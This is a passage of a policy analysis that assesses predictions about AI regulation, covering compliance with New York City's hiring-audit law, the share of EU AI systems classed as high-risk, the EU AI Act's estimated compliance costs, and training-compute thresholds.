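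The study found no audit for about 95% of employers, but it cannot show how many of them broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and two companies can use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. If 16 of the 267 employers used a tool covered by the law, 14 audits would mean that almost 90% complied. If 134 did, compliance would be about 10%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

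Most of the sample consisted of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the publication rate they found.

Later evidence also suggests that few companies publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but exemptions alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

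The audits that employers publish may be the flattering ones. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone suing for discrimination. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence that the law made hiring fairer.

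In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. All 32 companies had published audits, so the violation counts don't cover the many employers that had published none.

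The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but few applicants complained, and many never learn that software has rejected them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those two changes were probably the most likely to uncover employers that had published nothing.

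The law had some effect even though enforcement was weak. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes a lawyer saying some employers had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law, before the city had taken any enforcement action. A count of published audits leaves out such employers.

### How many rules applied as planned

The table splits the AI Act into parts because they had different dates and fates.

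| Measure | Planned date | Actual date | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: first eight bans | February 2025 | February 2025 | Applied as planned |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | Applied as planned |
| AI Act: transparency rules | August 2026 | August 2026 | Applied, with four more months for marking by older generative systems |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Now due December 2027 | Postponed and amended |
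| AI Act: high-risk systems in products | August 2027 | Now due August 2028 | Postponed and amended |
| Executive Order 14110: reporting | January 2024 | January 2024 | Applied as planned, revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 | Never | Withdrawn two days before |
| California SB 1047 | January 2025 | Never | Vetoed |
| Colorado AI Act | February 2026 | Never | Postponed, then replaced by a law due January 2027 |
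| New York City Local Law 144 | January 2023 | Enforced from July 2023 | Six months late, few published audits |

Three of the ten measures applied on the planned date and in the planned form, and one of those three lasted only a year. The transparency rules are not among the three only because older systems got extra time.

The success rate depends heavily on which measures are counted. If the AI Act is treated as one law and judged by its main requirements, the executive order is the only success among six measures. Leaving out SB 1047, which was only a bill, makes it one in five. Including every AI bill that a legislature has considered would push the rate towards zero, since most bills never pass.

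The table also over-represents failures, because several of these measures are well known partly for having been delayed or cancelled, while rules that start on time get less attention. The GDPR applied on schedule in May 2018, the first chip export controls took effect within two weeks of their announcement in October 2022, and California's SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. Adding these three to the six laws gives four successes in nine.

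The failures are also not independent. A single amending law postponed both sets of high-risk rules and gave older generative systems their extra time. The Trump administration revoked the executive order, withdrew the Diffusion Rule and joined the legal challenge in Colorado. The table therefore provides less evidence than ten independent cases would, and it does not imply a 30% chance that the next AI rule will start on time.

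## How many AI systems count as high-risk in the EU

Researchers can already check how much the high-risk rules cover by classifying a list of AI systems under the Act's criteria, although the rules do not apply yet. In 2021 the Commission predicted that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Three later studies reported figures between 18% and 30%, which suggests the prediction was too low. But none of them used a representative sample, and the most recent one counted companies instead of applications.

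### Where the estimate came from

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated that "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications should be high-risk. Commission staff based this on the proposal, which reserved high-risk status for "exceptional circumstances". They said they could not be precise because legislators had not yet decided which uses to put on the high-risk list. To estimate the cost of compliance, they multiplied the high-risk share by the cost if every AI application had to comply, which they put at no more than about €3 billion in 2025.

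The Commission's staff gave no other reason for the figure and cited no sample of AI systems. The figure was more a statement of how narrow the Commission wanted the rules to be than a measurement. It is also ambiguous, because "no more than" implies a single upper limit and the staff gave two numbers. One page later, they dropped the qualifier and wrote that an estimated 5% to 15% of applications were high-risk. Later studies have treated the figure as a range.

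### Two routes and an exemption

Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product regulated by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, but only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale, as they do for many medical devices. The second covers listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

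After the Commission made its estimate, legislators added Article 6(3), an exemption from the use route. A provider can declare that its system is not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Software that detects duplicate job applications could qualify, unlike software that ranks applicants. Systems that profile people never qualify. None of the studies below accounted for the exemption, so they probably overstate the share of systems that are high-risk.

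### Studies of AI systems

appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples and classified them under the drafts then available. It found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones (42%) and one that might be prohibited. The remaining 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

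Many of the unclear cases depended on how a single term is interpreted. Software that predicts when a machine will break down is often not part of the machine, so it is unclear whether it counts as a "safety component". The law requires banks to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether this means their detection software works "on behalf of" the police. It expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but reported that European institutions leaned towards the lower-risk class for most of these cases. If the institutions are right, the share of high-risk systems is not far above 15%, and appliedAI wrote that 18% fitted the upper end of the Commission's assumption.

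The 18% also depends heavily on which systems were in the library. It held roughly ten examples for each business function, regardless of how common such systems are in practice. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. Without human resources, the share falls to 10 of 96, or about 10%. The study also left out most industry-specific products, such as medical devices, and including them would probably have raised the share.

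In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues classified German AI products and projects under the Commission's original draft. They concluded that the Act would regulate about 30% of them, but warned that their database was not representative. This study is the closest match to the Commission's original prediction because it counted systems and used the draft that the prediction was about.

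The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines the 535 systems from Hauer's team with appliedAI's 106. Almost three in ten of the 641 are high-risk and about one in ten is unclear. Of appliedAI's 106 systems, 42 were unclear, so at most a few dozen of the 535 from Hauer's team were. The two teams classified different systems, but a difference that large suggests they also had different standards for calling a case unclear.

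Companies' own assessments were higher. In the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which appliedAI ran with several national AI associations, between 33% and 50% of 113 European start-ups said their main system would be high-risk. This is weak evidence, because only 65% of the start-ups had looked into the Act before the survey and the associations were campaigning to change it.

### Counting start-ups instead of applications

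The largest study since the Act became law is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026. It covered 628 German AI start-ups, 69 of which the institute could not classify. Of the other 559, it classified 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 as subject only to transparency rules and 270 as low-risk. Depending on how many of those 69 are high-risk, the high-risk share of all 628 is between 23% and 34%. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% "does not apply to German AI startups".

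However, the Commission's figure was a share of applications. The institute identified 2,451 uses of AI at the 628 start-ups, or 3.9 per start-up, and assigned each start-up the class of its riskiest use, so a company with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. The institute did not publish the high-risk share of the 2,451 uses, but that share can be estimated under different assumptions. The figures below assume that high-risk start-ups also average 3.9 uses.

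| Assumption | High-risk share of uses |
| --- | --- |
| Each high-risk start-up has one high-risk use | 6.5% |
| High-risk uses are spread at random across all start-ups | 7.2% |
| Half of the uses at high-risk start-ups are high-risk | 12.7% |
| All of the uses at high-risk start-ups are high-risk | 25.4% |

If high-risk uses are spread randomly among start-ups and each use has a probability *p* of being high-risk, a start-up with 3.9 uses has at least one high-risk use with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^3.9. Setting this equal to 25.4% gives *p* = 7.2%. If 5% to 15% of uses were high-risk, as the Commission predicted for applications, 18% to 47% of start-ups would have at least one, a range that includes the institute's result.

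High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies. A company that makes diagnostic software, for example, is likely to have several, so the true share is probably well above 7%. It exceeds 15% only if high-risk start-ups average at least 2.3 high-risk uses out of 3.9. The unit of counting could therefore explain the whole gap between the two figures or very little of it.

The Act classifies systems rather than uses, and a system is high-risk if any of its intended uses is. A language model compiled the institute's list from the start-ups' websites and may have split one product into several entries. A count of systems would probably fall between the counts of uses and start-ups.

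The Commission's one prediction about companies was that the "vast majority" of small and medium-sized enterprises would not be affected at all. The study doesn't contradict this, because AI start-ups are a small and unusual part of that group.

### The German sample

The start-ups came from a directory that lists companies that apply or are nominated by partners, mainly venture capital firms and tech companies. Each had to be headquartered in Germany and either have AI at its core or make significant use of it. It also had to be less than ten years old or have switched its core business to AI within the past ten years. These criteria exclude banks, large manufacturers and public authorities, although several of the listed high-risk uses, such as those in policing and migration, are mostly by governments. High-risk start-ups were concentrated in healthcare, transport and human resources,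 so a country with fewer start-ups in those fields would have a lower share of high-risk start-ups.

The high-risk share of start-ups could also fall without any change in the law if the number of generative AI start-ups keeps growing quickly. Of the 111 generative AI start-ups in the sample, 14 (12.6%) were high-risk, half the overall rate, while 66 had transparency obligations. The appliedAI Institute for Europe reports that the number of German generative AI start-ups grew by 130% over 2024.

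### How reliable the classifications are

The institute had five language models from 2024 and early 2025 vote on the risk class of each use, with ties going to the lower class. Two human reviewers then checked the results. The models had marked 197 of the 559 start-ups (35%) as high-risk, and the reviewers kept 142 (25%) in that class.

The reviewers found no high-risk start-ups that the models had missed. This may be because the models were overcautious, but the reviewers also saw the models' answers before giving their own, which makes it easier to agree with a "low-risk" label than to notice that it is wrong. The institute's reported accuracy of 89.6% therefore measures how often the reviewers accepted the models' answers, and an independent check could give a lower figure.

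*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark (2026)* tested a language model that could look up the Act's text. The model identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correct. Such error rates matter more when high-risk systems are rare. If 100 of 1,000 systems are high-risk, and a model finds 88 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, it will report 133 high-risk systems, a third too many.

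People find the classification difficult too. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. In a first group of 11, only half of those who gave feedback felt confident using the questionnaire on their own. Of the 67 people in a second group, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about product safety laws and outside assessments. The study measured confidence and difficulty, so it does not show how many answers were correct.

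The institute also had an interest in finding a high share. Bavaria's digital ministry paid for the study as part of a programme that helps companies comply with the Act, and the institute used the study to argue for postponing the high-risk rules and giving start-ups more support. But the institute published its code, and both its tie-breaking rule and its reviewers' corrections lowered the figure. Its decision to ignore the Article 6(3) exemption probably matters more. Still, the exemption would have to remove 58 of the 142 high-risk start-ups to bring the share down to 15%, and it doesn't apply to those that are high-risk because of product safety laws.

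### What the draft guidelines change

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, after the institute had finished its study. They explain how the Commission reads Article 6 and give examples of systems on both sides of the line. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several readings that would make more systems high-risk:

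- A provider that markets a system for almost any purpose cannot avoid high-risk status just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. This could bring in some general-purpose assistants.
- Having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.
- Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into modules, or into several AI agents, that jointly influence a decision about someone.
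- Software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient can be a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak.

Other interpretations reduce the number of systems that count as high-risk. Software for critical infrastructure is not high-risk if it only informs operators or optimises performance. Educational software that gives students ongoing feedback is generally not high-risk, while software that determines their grades typically is. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's instructions qualifies for the exemption. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that cybersecurity tools and systems for lawyers are not high-risk. This may settle some of appliedAI's 42 unclear cases from 2023, since 11 of them came from IT, security and legal departments.

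The Commission also tried to resolve the inconsistency that Schnitzer and colleagues had observed in how EU laws define "safety component." According to the law firm Arthur Cox, only the AI Act's own definition counts when classifying a system under the Act. But the Omnibus, which took effect after the draft came out, narrowed the term and the Act's scope. The institute had expected the Omnibus to change only the dates, so its figure may be slightly too high under the current law.

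The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have reclassified a sample of systems under the draft, so it is unclear whether the guidelines will raise or lower the share of systems that count as high-risk.

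### Verdict on the 5% to 15%

The prediction is unmeasured because nobody has classified a representative sample of AI systems. Legislators have changed the rules since 2021, so one could also call the prediction overtaken, but the two routes to high-risk status remain, and classifying such a sample would still be a fair test.

The evidence suggests that the lower half of the Commission's range of 5% to 15% was too low. Hauer and colleagues' 30% and appliedAI's 18% are both shares of systems, and even on the assumption most favourable to the Commission, 6.5% of the German start-ups' uses are high-risk. It is much less clear that the true share exceeds 15%, because the exemption and the Omnibus both reduce it and the samples contain many systems from healthcare and human resources. For a forecast made now, 10% to 25% of systems is more defensible than the Commission's range.

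## What the EU AI Act was expected to cost

The Commission estimated that the high-risk rules would cost €100 million to €500 million. It based this on the EU's total investment in AI, the share of systems that count as high-risk, the cost of developing an average system and the cost of making that system comply. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) had worked out most of these figures for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. A few months later, the Center for Data Innovation used the same study and arrived at €31 billion.

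### The Commission's calculation

Renda and colleagues, a team from CEPS and two consultancies, used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating the cost of rules. They listed the tasks each requirement involves, estimated how many minutes an average company would need, multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour and added other expenses, such as security tests. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the five requirements would cost €29,277, though the Commission counted only three of the five.

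| Requirement | Cost per system | In the Commission's total? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No |

Commission staff reasoned that companies have to make sure their products work with or without a law, so testing for robustness is an extra cost only for those with poor practices. They treated human oversight as a running cost for the companies that use AI, and their total covers only suppliers. From the remaining €10,780, the European Commission reached its total in five steps:

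1. Round the cost of the three requirements to €10,000 per system.
2. Deduct about a third as business as usual, which leaves €6,000 to €7,000.
3. Divide by the development cost of €170,000. The staff gave the result as "roughly 4-5%", although it is actually 3.5% to 4.1%.
4. Apply that percentage to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI in 2025, €65 billion. This gives about €3 billion if every AI system had to comply.
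5. Take 5% to 15% of €3 billion, the expected high-risk share. This gives €150 million to €450 million, which the staff widened to €100 million to €500 million.

They added about €100 million for verification, meaning the cost of proving to an outside body that a system complies.

The same calculation can start from the number of systems. At €170,000 per system, an investment of €65 billion pays for about 382,000 systems. If 10% of them are high-risk and each costs €6,500 to bring into compliance, the total is about €250 million.

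### How solid the inputs were

The €170,000 average cost per system is a round $200,000 converted into euros. If the average system costs twice as much and compliance costs the same per system, €65 billion pays for half as many systems and the total compliance cost falls by half.

The wage matters just as much, because the €10,780 is entirely staff time. Renda and colleagues presented their figures to a workshop of experts, most of whom said that €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. In 2025 the Commission used €40 an hour for similar staff, which would raise the cost per system by a quarter. But the time estimates date from before language models could draft technical documents, so some of the work may now take less time.

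The business-as-usual factor also depends on assumptions. Renda and colleagues assumed that companies could avoid at most half of the cost, and that sectors that handle a lot of data were better prepared. They deducted only 9% based on their estimates of preparedness for 2020. The deduction rose to 36% for 2025 because they assumed that other sectors would catch up with the IT industry after the law arrived, which they expected in 2022. The Commission deducted a similar share after already excluding robustness testing on the grounds that companies do it anyway, so it may have deducted some of the same work twice.

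The Commission's total leaves out some costs, including human oversight by companies that use high-risk systems. The Commission still called the total a maximum, partly because it used the highest investment forecast. Commission staff put oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for a company that uses a high-risk system. If each of the 38,000 high-risk systems had a single user, oversight would cost €190 million to €310 million a year, about as much as all the supplier costs the Commission counted. Some users would have supervised the software anyway, but many systems have more than one user.

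The estimates for verification are also weak. The Commission estimated that an outside body would charge €3,000 to €7,500 to review a system's documentation. For comparison, it cited French and Dutch security certificates that cost €25,000 to €40,000. Renda and colleagues also included testing and audits, and estimated €23,000 per system, or €16,800 if the product already had to pass an outside assessment.

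Renda and colleagues estimated a total cost of €1.45 billion for 2025, half of it for assessments of high-risk systems. This is more than twice the Commission's upper figure of about €600 million, though both used largely the same data. Part of the difference is justified, because Renda and colleagues assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside assessment, while the Commission's proposal let most providers of stand-alone systems check their own.

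### The Board's objections

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before publication, rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment after a meeting in December 2020. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) gives three main reasons, one of which is that the draft did not make clear how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether those costs would keep small companies out of the market.

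The Board approved the second draft in March 2021 but still found that it did "not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and did not give their sources. The Board asked for a detailed explanation of where and why the costs differed from those in the supporting study.

The published version partly did this by naming the study and giving reasons for setting aside two of the five requirements. However, it also described its estimates as "taken from" the study, and someone who read only that chapter would not learn that the study's own total for high-risk AI was €1.45 billion. The Board had identified the right problem, since most of the later argument was about which parts of the study to use.

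### The €31 billion estimate

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller announced the Center for Data Innovation's estimate, which can be reproduced from the study by Renda and colleagues. The full €29,277 is 17.2% of €170,000. In the higher of the study's two forecasts, EU investment in AI rises from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025 and totals €182 billion over the five years. Taking 17.2% of that total gives €31.3 billion.

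CEPS replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It guessed that Mueller had done roughly this and called the result grossly exaggerated. It objected that Mueller had applied the cost to all AI systems, when the study put the high-risk share at 10%, and pointed out that companies already meet some of the requirements.

The table goes from Mueller's figure to the Commission's one assumption at a time, using the study's numbers.

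| What the figure covers | Cost | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI systems, five requirements, 2021–2025 | €31.3 billion | |
| The same, but only for 2025 | €11.4 billion | 2.7 times |
| Only high-risk systems (10%) | €1.14 billion | 10 times |
| After deducting business as usual (36%) | €726 million | 1.6 times |
| Only the three requirements the Commission counted | €267 million | 2.7 times |

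The last figure is near the middle of the Commission's range. The difference between five years and one is only a matter of presentation. Of the other three steps, coverage is the largest, accounting for about 60% of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale.

CEPS was right that Mueller overstated the draft's coverage. The draft listed particular high-risk uses within sectors, whereas Mueller wrote that more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, would be high-risk. In education, for example, the draft covered software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not most other software that schools use. Even if 35% of all AI were high-risk, Mueller's method would give €11 billion over five years instead of €31 billion.

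The other steps are more debatable. CEPS objected to leaving out the business-as-usual deduction, but the size of that deduction was a guess. CEPS did not object to counting all five requirements, since its own researchers had done so. Correcting only the coverage would have given €1.14 billion for 2025, still more than twice the top of the Commission's range for compliance costs.

Mueller also predicted that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. That estimate is high even on his own assumptions. If companies keep their budgets fixed and compliance adds 17.2% to every euro they spend on AI, the amount left for AI falls by 14.7%. It would fall further only if they also cut their budgets. If only 10% of systems bear the cost, the overall fall is about 1.5%. The summary published by ITIF, the Center's parent organisation, lists further losses that Mueller did not quantify,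 such as slower digitisation and founders moving abroad.

### Quality management systems

The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The disagreement over whether to count its cost affects Mueller's estimate that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, but not the €31 billion estimate, which can be reproduced without that cost.

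Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 at the start and €71,400 a year after that. Setting up the quality management system accounts for €80,000 to €160,000 of the initial cost, and most of the rest is for an information security system, outside audits and the paperwork for one product. A company that already has a quality management system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800.

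CEPS complained that the €400,000 differed from its own numbers and suggested that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400. Mueller probably did, but the study does the same addition and gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of this size. Mueller's figure is a fair report of the study's upper limit for a company that starts from nothing, but it is a poor guide to what a typical provider would pay.

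The evidence behind these numbers is thin. They come from interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, who based them on the EU's rules for medical devices. At the workshop, six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic estimates.

Mueller added that €400,000 would take about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the claim and specified a profit margin of 10%. However, most of the cost arises only once, and the €71,400 for later years is about 7% of the same profit. Voss also described €10 million as the turnover of the average small or medium-sized European firm. The Commission put the average value added of such firms, which is what they earn after paying for supplies, at €174,000 a year. The typical small firm is thus much smaller than the one in the example and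 could not afford even the low end of these costs.

The Commission left quality management out of its cost estimate for two reasons. Companies whose products already need an outside assessment have a quality management system, and companies that sell remote biometric identification can be presumed to have one because their customers would insist on it. Neither reason covers a start-up that sells software for sorting CVs. In a later document, the Commission estimated that up to 7,425 companies provide high-risk AI. If one in five of them had to set up a quality management system at €80,000 to €160,000, the one-off cost would be €120 million to €240 million. Nobody knows whether one in five is realistic, but the omitted cost could plausibly be as large as the low end of the Commission's whole estimate.

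### The savings claimed for the Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 without producing a new cost estimate. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reuses the totals from 2021 and calculates how much the proposed changes would save.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
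| No legal duty to ensure staff's AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| High-risk rules wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |

In a press release reproduced in CDE Almería's *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions*, the Commission promised savings of "at least €225 million per year" from simplifications for smaller companies, such as simpler technical documentation. These companies include small mid-caps, which are too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than about 750 employees.

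The working document attributes only €2.5 million of the saving to simpler documentation. Adding the €222.75 million for AI literacy gives €225.25 million, which is probably the source of the €225 million in the press release. If so, about 99% of the saving has nothing to do with documentation, and most of it would go to companies that only use AI. A €225 million saving from documentation alone would be hard to reconcile with the 2021 estimate, because it is 45% of the highest figure for all compliance with the high-risk rules and more than twice the lowest.

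There is no contradiction, because the 2021 estimate did not include the literacy duty. Legislators added the duty later, and no impact assessment had covered it. The Commission estimates that the duty costs about as much as the high-risk rules. This estimate is rough, because the €1,000 per company is the staff's guess at what companies spend beyond the training they would provide anyway.

The €2.5 million saving is inconsistent with the document's own assumptions. The document starts with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumes that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. That makes about 520 companies, but the document gives 1,250. With 520, the saving would be about €1 million.

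The European Commission's *Digital Package* Q&A page mentions 8,250 companies that would benefit from simpler rules. This matches the total of 1,250 small mid-caps and 7,000 small and medium-sized firms that would get a simpler quality management requirement. Commission staff gave no estimate of what those 7,000 firms would save, although quality management may be the most expensive requirement a small provider faces.

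The estimated saving from waiting for standards depends on a survey about how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. The respondents were companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the Act. A fifth of them expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the other 40% could not say. The Commission's average of 34% can be reproduced by counting the first group as 80%, the next two as the midpoints of their ranges, and those who could not say as zero. Without that last group, the average would be 57% and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million a year. Judging by the percentages, probably only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

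The Commission then appears to have counted too many years of savings from waiting for standards. On its Digital Package page, it promises that simplifying data, AI and cybersecurity rules will save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The working document's total of €5.05 billion equals all the one-off savings plus exactly three years of the annual ones. That total includes €612 million from waiting for standards, at €204 million a year. But the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by at most 16 months, which would save at most €272 million at that rate.

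### General-purpose models and actual spending

The 2021 estimate also doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, because the rules for them were added later. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated in 2023 that compliance would cost developers of these models 0.07% to 1.34% of their investment. For a developer that invests €100 million in a model, that is €70,000 to €1.34 million. The percentage is probably lowest for the largest models, because documentation costs rise more slowly than training costs.

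This estimate is hard to test, even though the rules have applied since August 2025, because developers rarely publish what they spend on compliance and would have done some of the work without the Act. The largest developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities before the EU required it, and some must now also comply with California's law.

The AI Pact survey is the best official evidence from companies on the cost of the high-risk rules, but it recorded expected costs, not actual ones. It also asked about the cost of AI literacy, and about 36% of respondents expected to pay up to €10,000 a year, 17% expected €10,000 to €50,000, and 11% expected more. The rest gave no estimate. Almost half of the companies surveyed had more than 750 employees, and all had volunteered to prepare early, so the answers are weak evidence about a typical small provider.

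### Verdicts

| Prediction | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Commission: €100–500 million for high-risk AI in 2025 | Overtaken |
| Commission: €6,000–7,000 per system by 2025 | Overtaken |
| Renda and colleagues: €1.45 billion in 2025 | Overtaken |
| Mueller: €31 billion over 2021–2025 | Wrong |
| Mueller: almost 20% less AI investment | Overtaken |
| Mueller: up to €400,000 for a small business | Overtaken |
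| Commission: €225 million a year saved by the Omnibus | Unmeasured, as the estimate starts in 2027 |
| The Future Society: 0.07–1.34% of investment | Unmeasured |

Most of these predictions have been overtaken by events, because the high-risk rules did not apply by 2025. The exception is Mueller's estimate of €31 billion, which would have been far too high even if the rules had started on time, because of its assumption about coverage.

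The Commission's figure may contain two errors that partly cancel out. It seems to understate the cost per system, because it leaves out quality management and assumes low wages, and to overstate the number of systems. The 2021 calculation implies about 38,000 new high-risk systems a year, while the 2025 document implies at most 7,425 companies that provide them. Each company would have to launch five a year, although Commission staff wrote in 2021 that most small firms would produce one or two AI applications of any kind. The 2025 count leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, but they probably don't account for the whole difference. US agencies' cost totals were often too high because of similar overcounting.

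These sources are consistent with annual compliance costs of between €50 million and €1.8 billion once the rules apply. The low figure assumes 7,425 systems at €6,500 each. The high figure assumes that a quarter of 382,000 systems are high-risk and cost €18,600 each, which is Renda and colleagues' estimate excluding what companies would spend anyway. A few hundred million euros a year is still a reasonable central guess, but the Commission's range of €100 million to €500 million is much too narrow given what anyone knew in 2021 or knows now.

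## How many models cross compute thresholds, and whether they are the right ones

Much of the disagreement over the AI Act's cost came from uncertainty about how many systems are high-risk. A compute threshold should be easier to apply, because a developer only has to compare a model's training compute with a legal limit. In 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many models would exceed the limits in EU and US rules. There is an older dispute about whether the models above these limits would be the most capable ones.

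### Estimating training compute

A language model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. For each parameter, processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

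DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. These active parameters are the ones that count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

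Another method starts from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

Many developers publish neither kind of information. For their models, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of AI models, estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and found the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

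The total also depends on which computation counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage of training, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A recital of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

### The thresholds in law

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
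| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Withdrawn |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, due to apply in January 2027 |

The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. The executive order set the same figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a code of practice in the United Kingdom uses comparable benchmarks but has no statutory force.

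In the EU, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as systemic on other grounds. In California, the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

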